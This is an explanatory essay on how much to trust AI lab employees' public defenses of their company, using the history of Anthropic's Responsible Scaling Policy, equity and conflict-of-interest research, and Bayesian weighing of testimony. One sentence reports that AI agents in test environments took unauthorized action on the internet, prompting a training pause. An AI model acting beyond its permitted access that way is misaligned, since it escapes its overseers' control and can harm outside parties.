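# Whether to discount AI lab employees' public defenses of their own employer

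## What is the dispute, and what happened with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy?

Companies that build advanced AI publish policies on how they will handle its dangers, and some of their employees defend those policies under their own names on public forums where critics reply. Much of this happens on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users worried about the risks of AI long before there were chatbots. The employees often know things that outsiders don't, but they also draw a salary from the company, and many hold equity in it. People disagree about how much to believe them. They keep returning to the case of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable.

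In October 2023, a month after Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at the company, posted a defense of such policies. *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) opens by disclosing that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. He therefore knew the document about as well as anyone could, but his job, his part in writing it and, if Anthropic paid him the way start-ups usually pay researchers, his equity gave him reasons to favor it. Readers with no independent knowledge of the policy had to decide how much weight to give his endorsement.

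A speaker has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from what listeners believe, whether or not this changes what they say. Equity means shares or options in the employer, whose value rises and falls with the company's success. Discounting a statement means being less persuaded by it than if it came from someone equally well informed with nothing at stake.

A reader can discount a statement without accusing its author of lying. Hubinger may well have meant every word, and a reader could still reason that someone who thought the policy worthless would probably not have helped to write it, or would not have posted about it. A discounted statement still carries some weight, and the two sides disagree about how much.

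### What the policy promised

In version 1.0 of the policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that govern work with dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Each level came with a list of required protections. If its models became too dangerous for its existing protections, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It would test for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. If a test came up positive before the protections were ready, it would stop training.

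Anthropic also committed in the policy to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". It added in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic could loosen the policy's restrictions in two ways. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help govern the company, though Anthropic expected most amendments to be "incremental". Anthropic could also imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, which does not much resemble a commercial rival pulling ahead. Even in such an emergency, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments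 and would make its case in public as far as possible.

Version 2 had a broader escape clause. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes it as saying that Anthropic "might lower" its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge how large the overall risk was, including its own share, and press the US government for regulation. Version 2 kept the main promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, still called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

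### What employees told people

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bound the company "to a mast", as Odysseus had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Habryka was asking because he believed Anthropic had already broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push forward the state of the art. Many employees disputed that, but they told him that the RSP, unlike the earlier promise, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Some added that the company meant to protect its models against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

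These were private conversations, and the account comes from one of the company's persistent critics, but Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes the same sequence. Employees first reassured him with the promise not to push the frontier, and later they cited the RSP instead as the reason to worry less. One exchange took place in writing. In 2023, a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger answered that the conditions "are very clear", that the critic evidently hadn't read the document, and that he was disappointed in "these sort of exceedingly lazy takes". In the same comment, he said he thought the policy's safeguards were insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe, so he was defending only the policy's clarity.

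By Mowshowitz's account, Hubinger also saw a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force a pause. The subject had come up in a thread under Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023), a post on pauses and scaling policies. Habryka then created a market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments*, on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. People could bet on whether the commitments, as they stood on 28 October 2023, would cause Anthropic to hold back scaling for at least one month. Habryka and Hubinger would decide the answer together, with five other people in reserve in case they disagreed.

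One trader objected that the bar was too low because Anthropic might stop for a month or two, make a token improvement and carry on. Another asked what would happen if the company dropped the commitments. The reply was that unless the new ones were at least roughly as strict, the market would resolve as "No", since "the current commitments did indeed not really matter". Traders at one point put the chance of a pause at 11%, but Mowshowitz reports that it was about zero by April 2026.

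### Version 3.0 and its defenders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic explains why in the introduction to a later revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argues that if one developer stopped to build protections while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore split the policy into plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It says this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

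The policy still includes some promises to delay, in an appendix. Anthropic will delay if it has a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and it cannot yet match them. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether either condition holds. In place of the old thresholds, it now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals it grades itself on, and Risk Reports, which describe how dangerous it thinks its models are. Outsiders are to review the Risk Reports.

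Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, expressed more regret, saying "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". The fullest defense was Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. He is married to the company's president, which he disclosed in 2023.

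His first reply to the charge of a broken promise is that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had wanted scaling policies to pressure companies to build protections, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of that needed ironclad commitments. He says many people assumed at the time that he wanted a voluntary pause, and they criticized him for being unrealistic.

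Second, Karnofsky points out that there were escape clauses from the start. METR's original description of such policies suggested that a company might allow itself some flexibility in case less cautious rivals rushed ahead. He also thinks the old commitments had become harmful. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within about two years, and people generally took the old RSP to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or doing something with much the same effect. He didn't think that would be a good idea for Anthropic. He also worried that the rule would discourage honest risk assessment, because staff would constantly need to argue that a model hadn't reached a threshold to avoid the consequences of admitting that it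 had.

In the comments, Karnofsky added a third point, responding to a critic who had written that people relied on the promise and made career decisions because of it. He granted that this was probably partly true, but he was surprised at how few people could say who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. He had mostly seen the one quotation from Hubinger.

These replies defend the new policy better than they answer Habryka. Karnofsky's hopes in 2023 do not establish what Anthropic's staff told people in 2023 and 2024, when he did not work there. Habryka exempts him, saying that he had been clear and consistent in their conversations. Karnofsky also concedes the main point about impressions, writing that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself to the mast and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Version 2's escape clauses did not cover what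 happened, because they required a rival to have crossed the line or be about to, and Mowshowitz stresses that under version 3 Anthropic is willing to cross it first.

The request for specifics is fair, and the public record contains few. Habryka reports conversations without naming most of the people in them. The best evidence on this point comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks version 3 is an improvement and had little to gain from criticizing his colleagues and himself. He wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a "much more ironclad view of these commitments" than made sense. He called this poor judgment and included himself among those who had acted poorly.

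Hubinger's reply was narrower. He said he had been answering someone who claimed that the RSP did not make its conditions for pausing clear, when it stated them in bold type on the second page. He had never claimed that Anthropic could not change those conditions. He now thinks people should put less weight on the theory behind such policies. He says he always made plain that the theory depended on governments turning the policies into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

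Habryka didn't accept this. The critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and that turned out to depend on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because if they didn't, they could change the document. He compared Hubinger's defense to that of a website that assures a worried user its privacy policy clearly forbids sharing private messages, changes the policy a week later, shares the messages, and then says it had only been describing the text. Thomas, though candid about the general pattern, sided with Hubinger and called the quotation a bad example of it. Hubinger has a case on the wording, since he described the document correctly and it did allow for amendment. But someone reading the exchange in 2023 would have come away thinking that doubts about a pause, which were sound, came from not having read the policy.

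Nearly all of this discussion was about the merits of the policy and the meaning of "commitment", a word Mowshowitz and Habryka now want Anthropic's staff to use less freely. One commenter under Karnofsky's post called it "truly astonishing" that people could write such long responses without mentioning the obvious financial conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, as did Karnofsky through his marriage. The comment contains no evidence that money changed anyone's view of the RSP, and Karnofsky's wealth doesn't weaken his arguments. But readers needed to know about his financial interest to decide how much to take on his word, such as his judgment that a pause would be bad for the world as well as for Anthropic.

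### Mistaken, or overstated?

Anthropic has since paused twice anyway. In September 2026 it temporarily halted some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after AI agents in test environments took unauthorized action on the internet, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model while researchers developed new protections. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

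The six-week delay is longer than the month in Habryka's market, but that market was about the October 2023 commitments, which Anthropic had already replaced. The delay fits better with an Anthropic employee's comment under Karnofsky's post that if a company like this pauses, it will be because its leaders would have wanted to pause even without a policy. Mowshowitz had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost to itself. That cost is hard to see so far. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

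The employees who said in 2023 and 2024 that the policy would bind the company may have been sincerely mistaken. They may have believed the company would stop, perhaps because people around them believed it too, without thinking hard enough about what would happen once stopping would hurt it. Thomas's account tends to support this explanation. He says that no version of the RSP defined "commitment" or specified what would follow from breaking one, and that there was no secret internal version that did. Staff relied instead on the authors' intentions and a shared sense of what was reasonable.

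The other possibility is that they knew the board could rewrite the policy and privately gave that more weight than they let on to critics and recruits. Habryka doubts that anyone deceived the senior people. "They drafted the RSP!", he writes, and they were probably involved in changing it. He adds that they benefited hugely, since the policy got critics off their backs, and that they are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. That shows a motive, but the public evidence can't settle what they believed at the time.

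People deciding in 2024 whether to work at Anthropic or campaign for regulation instead heard that the company had bound itself to pause, and they made plans based on that. Whether the speaker was knowingly overstating or sincere made little difference to them, because they were misinformed either way. A sincere speaker would have made the claim with more conviction, and checking the speaker's honesty would only have made it more persuasive.

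## How far do money, colleagues and contracts bias what employees say?

Employees can be sincere and still be wrong in their company's favor. Someone whose savings are in company shares would like the company to turn out well, and someone who spends every day among people who believe in the company may stop noticing the case against it. Contracts and press rules, by contrast, can keep employees' opinions from the public without changing what they believe.

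### Money

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts its value at the end of the first day at about $1.76 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that its 5,300 or so employees held an estimated $232 billion at the offer price. That is about $44 million each, but early hires pull the average up. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which would put the typical stake at around $10 million. Estimates of how many hold $100 million or more range from at least 400 to about 600.

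If money biases employees' public defenses of their company, it probably does so by influencing what they believe. They are unlikely to be calculating what a forum comment will earn them. If a LessWrong comment somehow raised Anthropic's value by one part in a million, an employee with $10 million in shares would gain $10. But a person with most of their wealth in one company has a strong reason to hope that it is doing good, and may question favorable arguments less hard than unfavorable ones. They may also worry about their job, or about shares they haven't earned yet. Leaders have a more direct financial incentive, because their decisions can move the share price by several percent. Each of the seven cofounders holds about $20 billion in shares, so a 5% fall would cost each of them $1 billion.

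Most employees can't yet sell most of their stock. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company announces its 2026 earnings. Until then, nearly all of their new wealth depends on the share price.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites a single unnamed source as saying that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant told Mills that an interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. This question may not screen people well, since applicants can guess the answer the interviewer wants. The reason someone joined is also a poor guide to what they have at stake now. Employees' options let them buy shares at an average of $2.91. The people who joined when the shares were worth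 least probably cared least about the money, but they now tend to have the most of it.

Giving shares away may not remove the financial bias. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation program. The company adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every one that a newer employee pledges. An Anthropic employee has written that the match covers up to half of an early employee's equity and up to a quarter of a later one's. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the company pays the match in its own stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this class of stock as identical to ordinary shares except on voting and conversion, so the value of the match also depends on the share price.

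Suppose an early employee with $40 million in shares pledges half to charity. The employee keeps $20 million, and charities are due the other $20 million plus a $60 million match. Before the pledge, a 10% fall in the share price would have cost the employee $4 million. Now it costs the employee $2 million and the charities $8 million. An employee who cares only about personal wealth has less at stake, but the stake rises from $4 million to $10 million for one who cares about the charities' money as much as their own. An altruist may also be less on guard against this kind of interest. Someone who would be ashamed to defend a policy for the sake of a bigger house may see nothing wrong in hoping that money for malaria nets doesn't disappear.

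Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but these pledges are not legally binding. The $156 billion estimate of the company's charitable commitments that Canelakes discusses does not count these pledges.

### The argument over equity

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, posted about his decision to join Anthropic. He planned to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company and with its equity losing value, but he recognized "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he was taking equity when his work on Claude's character might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe.

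Another Anthropic employee with equity replied that the equity barely affected their judgment. They had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't recall ever thinking about their shares while doing so. A critic answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The critic is right, and not noticing a bias proves little, because someone with an unconscious bias wouldn't notice it either. Arguing for costly measures is better evidence, because it is something the employee did. But outsiders can't check it, and nobody can list the times they let something pass without realizing it.

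The employee also pointed out that pledging half their equity had felt easy, and that someone motivated by money would put more effort into reducing their taxes. This is fair evidence that they don't much want to be richer, but weaker evidence about whether they want Anthropic to succeed, which is what matters once half the shares are going to charity.

The employee argued that their own pledge made little difference, because colleagues who want to fund similar causes hold vastly more equity than any one person. Even without any shares, they said, they would have had 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to prosper. They thought most people reading the thread were in a similar position. The argument is plausible, since employees' pledges are worth an estimated $23 billion before the match. If it is right, giving up one's shares would do little to remove the bias, though the size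 of the bias would still be unknown. Anthropic employees with no shares would also have much the same interest, as would people at the charities that hope for the money.

The employee's last argument was that social and professional surroundings distort judgment far more than equity does. They thought even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco had easily ten times the effect of equity. A commenter was willing to accept this but drew the opposite conclusion, that employees should refuse the equity and also have a plan for dealing with their friends' influence. The second bias doesn't excuse the first, and when both favor the company they add up. They are also hard to separate when nearly everyone on a team has become rich through the same shares. If the employee's comparison is correct, though, readers should discount a researcher without equity nearly as much as one who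 has it.

Carlsmith conceded more: he thought equity could bias what people believe, and could also set their interests against the world's even when they saw the facts clearly, because the right decision might cost them a lot of money. He decided to accept equity for the time being, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own security and freedom, and to keep the decision under review.

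### Can people tell when they are biased?

Researchers have studied this question closely in auditors, because an auditor is supposed to judge a company's accounts impartially while being paid by that company. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them.

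In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the four largest American firms. They told half to imagine that the company in question had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, against 21% in the second. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. The first group also gave somewhat more favorable valuations, but that difference was not statistically significant.

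The effect is modest, but the auditors were also under only modest pressure, with no real client and no money at stake. They also had reason to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

In a second experiment, 112 people acted out the sale of a company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first gave a public opinion of the company's value. Then they gave the experimenter a private one, after being told to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming close to a panel of professors' figure. A third experiment varied how close the agents were to the people they represented. In both experiments, people who had acted as advocates remained biased when they tried to be objective. Their private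 opinions were consistent with their public ones, and the researchers concluded that they believed what they had said.

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe a similar bias in mock lawsuits in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of participants read the same papers from a case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant took each side, and both guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Those on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $14,500 higher on average. In another version, 28% of pairs who knew their sides before reading the papers failed to settle, against 6% of pairs who learned their sides afterwards, so much of the bias seems to have arisen during the reading. A Management And Accounting Web summary of an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore mentions further evidence that people can't control their biases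 even when they try.

These results count heavily against the argument that an employee would notice if equity were affecting their judgment. They are less useful for estimating the size of the effect on a forum. Whether a safeguard is good enough is at least as ambiguous as an accounting problem, and the stakes are millions of times larger than $3. But the experimenters assigned people to sides, whereas Anthropic's employees chose the company, often because they already thought well of its approach, so some of their good opinion would exist without the job. An employee on LessWrong also has to face skeptical readers, which the mock agents did not. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people's judgments move toward the known preferences of those they must answer to, so these readers might offset some of the pull from coworkers. The lawsuit experiment suggests that an opinion formed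 before joining is less suspect than one formed after years of reading the evidence as an employee.

### Colleagues and loyalty

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh thinks the company hires altruistic people and that this is part of the problem. If employees believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. They also have a reason to think badly of the rivals, because the more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the harder it is to defend racing against it.

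Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to think that work they had been proud of might have made the world worse. Being surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people with the same biases made those biases harder to see. "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left," Zarkesh writes.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the general promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy was that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped. That may well be true, but Zarkesh says employees have a motive to hold this kind of belief about rivals. An employee's word is therefore weaker support for it than for a claim about, say, how Anthropic runs its tests.

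The letter is one person's account, and people who leave are not a random sample of employees. Those who leave with doubts are more likely to write about them, as Jacob Coxon did after resigning as a researcher in September over safety concerns. Leaving also brings new influences. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations over the next three months with journalists, people in AI safety and people at other labs. Anyone who has given up a job also has some reason to conclude that they were right to. The change of mind could reflect a bias that wore off, a new one that set in, or both. The account is more credible because Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit, including for its recent delay in training a new model, and describes a specific way the bias works. If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic's staff should be more pessimistic about rival companies than equally informed people elsewhere, which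 a survey could check.

The employee in the thread under Carlsmith's post, who thought equity hardly mattered, largely agreed about the other pressures. They said the pressures on their own thinking included having a stable, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and enjoying being in the know. So a current employee who defends taking equity and a former one who criticizes the company both regard social pressure as serious, and their agreement is better evidence than either account alone.

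### Contracts, press rules and who gets heard

In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's earned equity, dropped this non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers, and released former employees from it unless the promise was mutual.

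Soon afterwards Oliver Habryka wrote, in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign such agreements and to promise never to mention them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that the company had never tied the agreements to earned equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them on 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

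A former employee who had left in 2022 then wrote that their own agreement explicitly barred them from discussing its terms or even its existence. Anthropic replied that it did not deny having offered confidential agreements, and it released this person from theirs entirely. Habryka called the original statement a lie, while the former employee thought McCandlish might not have known. Other commenters said that such clauses were standard in severance letters, and someone who had left in 2023 had never received one. Either way, a cofounder had publicly defended the company with a statement that was wrong on an important point, and readers found out only because someone who had signed an agreement could now speak.

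These agreements mostly bound people who had left, so they don't explain why current employees defend a company. But they silenced some of the people best placed to contradict those employees. While the agreements were secret, readers could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because of a contract.

Press rules also affect what current staff say. In another online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that large companies generally let employees speak to journalists or go on podcasts only if the company trusts them not to cause a damaging headline. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. The researcher says only true things in interviews but avoids some subjects, and thinks audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. Audiences therefore get filtered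 evidence, meaning true statements from someone who leaves out what points the other way. A critic in the discussion objected that listeners come away with a "false impression that the scientists have things under control".

Forum comments are less restricted than this. The same researcher considered an unauthorized interview much more serious than a provocative social media post, and the critic noted that one Anthropic researcher had apparently publicly called for a halt and kept his job. But employees can hold back even when no rule requires it. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind described a vague fear of speaking publicly at both companies, though in hindsight they often couldn't identify anything concrete worth fearing. At one point they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but were still afraid of angering people enough to lose the job.

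Employees also choose whether to join an argument. Suppose 100 of them are evenly split over a policy. If one in five supporters defends it online and one in fifty doubters criticizes it, readers will see ten defenders and one critic. Even if every comment is honest and carefully reasoned, readers will get a badly mistaken idea of what the staff think. Discounting each comment for its author's equity would not correct this, because the error comes from who chose to post.

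Medical research offers a comparison. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, combined the results of many earlier comparisons. It found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favorable conclusion overall. The sponsored studies generally did no worse on standard quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, so the bias may have come from other choices, such as which rival treatment to test against or which results to publish.

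Those percentages don't transfer to forum comments, because a drug company can control a study from its design to its publication, while an AI company usually has no say in what an employee writes on LessWrong. Manufacturers may also sponsor studies of products that are more likely to work, just as people may join the companies that deserve defending. But in both cases, checking each statement for errors is not enough, because a set of accurate statements can still heavily favor one side.

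## When does an insider's better information outweigh the bias?

An informed speaker with a stake in the answer can be a better guide than a neutral one who knows little. Anthropic's staff attend meetings that outsiders only hear about, and some have watched its leaders make decisions for years. When a false story about the company spreads, they may be the only people able to correct it.

Anthropic employees appealed to inside information in November 2025, after Mikhail Samin, who runs an AI governance nonprofit, argued on LessWrong that the company was untrustworthy and would stay so unless its governance changed. He cited softened promises, lobbying against regulation and statements by executives that he considered deceptive. One employee replied that they had a lot of non-public information pointing in very different directions, and that several of the post's quotations came from people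 they knew had lied about the company. A reader objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate comments like this, which amounted to asking for deference. The reader had a point, because a loyal employee could write the same comment even if their private information was weak.

Another employee gave a reason that outsiders can weigh. They thought it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were deceiving the staff in a coordinated way, because the company is full of the kind of people who quit OpenAI in protest at such conduct. They thought it much more likely that well-meaning leaders held biased beliefs about what was best, or reported things selectively in ways that didn't feel deceptive to them. This is a good argument against a conspiracy, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about sincere error, which the employee conceded was more likely and which the staff might well share.

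A commenter with two-thirds of their net worth in OpenAI shares added that outsiders underestimate how many things the leaders of AI companies handle at once, and how easily even a broadly trustworthy leader can neglect a few. An insider can often tell whether a bad decision was a scheme or an oversight. That knowledge helps in judging a careless email or a late report, but helps less in judging the rewriting of the RSP, which took about a year.

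Working at Anthropic also doesn't make someone an insider on every question. Another commenter in the thread thought that most safety-minded employees spend their time doing their jobs, not studying things like state legislation, and that many trust the leadership's statements more than they should. An engineer who defends the company's lobbying may know only what the policy team told everyone. Outsiders have worse problems with hearsay, though. Samin's post originally quoted an Anthropic employee, but the quotation turned out to be someone else's recollection of a conversation. He removed it when a commenter pointed this out.

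### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a reader can learn from an employee's defense. Suppose a company adopts a new safety policy. A well-informed employee who often comments on such policies can defend it, stay silent or criticize it. The reader initially thinks the policy is equally likely to be sound or unsound.

| What the employee does | Probability if the policy is sound | Probability if it is unsound | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new belief that it is sound |
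|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends it | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Stays silent | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Criticizes it | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the employee's response if the policy is sound, divided by its probability if the policy is unsound. A ratio of 1 means the response is not evidence either way. If the employee would defend a sound policy with probability 0.90 and an unsound one with probability 0.60, a reader who starts at even odds should, after a defense, put the probability that the policy is sound at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60), or 0.60.

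The defense is weak evidence for the policy because this employee would probably have defended a bad one too, though they would have been less likely to. Criticism is much stronger evidence because this employee would hardly ever criticize a good policy. It would take about six independent defenses to cancel out one criticism. Silence is informative only if the reader had reason to expect a comment, which is rarely true of any one employee.

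Now compare two people with no stake in the company. One knows as much as the employee and would endorse the policy with probability 0.80 if it was sound and 0.20 if it wasn't, so their endorsement would raise the reader's belief that the policy is sound to 0.80. The other has only skimmed a news story and would endorse a sound policy with probability 0.55 and an unsound one with probability 0.45, so their endorsement would raise that belief only to 0.55. The employee's endorsement is stronger evidence than the casual outsider's, because the employee's better information outweighs the bias, but weaker than that of the informed outsider, who has the same information without the bias. On many questions about AI companies, nobody is both well informed and disinterested.

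A defense is also more persuasive when it comes from an employee who sometimes criticizes their employer in public. If such an employee would criticize an unsound policy half the time and defend it only 30% of the time, their defense would have a ratio of 3 and would raise the reader's belief to 0.75.

If ten employees defended the policy and each had judged it independently, the reader could multiply their likelihood ratios, and belief in the policy would rise to about 98%. But colleagues usually share sources. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explains how to count the opinion of an expert, Y, who agrees with another expert, X. The reader multiplies the likelihood ratio for X's opinion by a second ratio, which is the probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if it is false. If Y is equally likely to agree in both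 cases, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing, even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time rather than always.

If nine of the ten employees are repeating what the first concluded, the reader should stay at 60%. The right figure for a real group is somewhere in between. Goldman says a second opinion helps if the second person would sometimes have caught the first person's mistake, either by studying the question independently or by testing the first person's reasons. A security engineer who tried to break a safeguard therefore adds much more to the assurance of the manager who approved it than ten people who read the same internal memo.

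### Arguments that readers can check

Employees often give reasons as well as an opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that someone who fully understands an argument has little left to learn from who made it. In his example, if a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, it is reasonable to believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good technical arguments with references that check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

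His explanation is that the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, which a reader who already has the arguments doesn't need. In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument). A conflict of interest also stops mattering once the reader has the argument, since a valid argument stays valid even if its author owns shares.

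Yudkowsky adds that reliance on authority never fully disappears, partly because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Employees, however, may know the counterevidence and have a reason to leave it out.

Yudkowsky takes up that problem in another essay, about filtered evidence. In his example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever the results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favors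 tails. The same true statement supports opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report.

The two essays are compatible because a reader can judge an employee's arguments separately from the employee's choice of which arguments to present. Suppose an employee writes that a model passed three safety tests and links to the results. A reader who checks the results doesn't need to trust the employee about those tests. But the reader still needs to know whether the model took only those three tests or ten, and on that question the employee's interest in the company matters as much as before.

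An interested party's argument can still deserve a hearing, and Yudkowsky warns that people use the charge of selective evidence as an excuse to dismiss whatever they dislike. Someone who already knows the best arguments on their own side of a dispute has no reason to suppose that an opponent is hiding better ones. Newcomers who have heard only one side should therefore discount the most for selection. A forum where critics reply helps, but critics can supply only the facts they know, so it does little to correct omissions about what happened inside the company.

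### Goldman's tests

Many readers can't judge the technical arguments themselves. Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the arguments each side makes, how many other experts agree with each side, what other experts think of the disputants' competence, the disputants' interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman's test for arguments doesn't require the reader to understand them fully. If one side keeps answering objections and the other keeps failing to, that is some evidence that the first side knows more, though Goldman admits that a polished debater can give the same impression. By this test, Hubinger did better on whether the RSP stated its conditions for pausing than on whether those conditions would ever make Anthropic pause. Counting the experts on each side can mislead, since experts who agree may be relying on the same sources.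 Credentials help little here, because many of the critics are respected AI researchers too.

On financial interests, Goldman cites a study of new cancer drugs in which 5% of company-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 38% of nonprofit-sponsored ones. But he recommends simply trusting the unbiased expert only when a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and no other reason to trust one over the other. Those conditions rarely hold in an argument about Anthropic. He also thinks a bias shared by a whole field or research group matters more than a financial one, because laypeople have more trouble seeing it.

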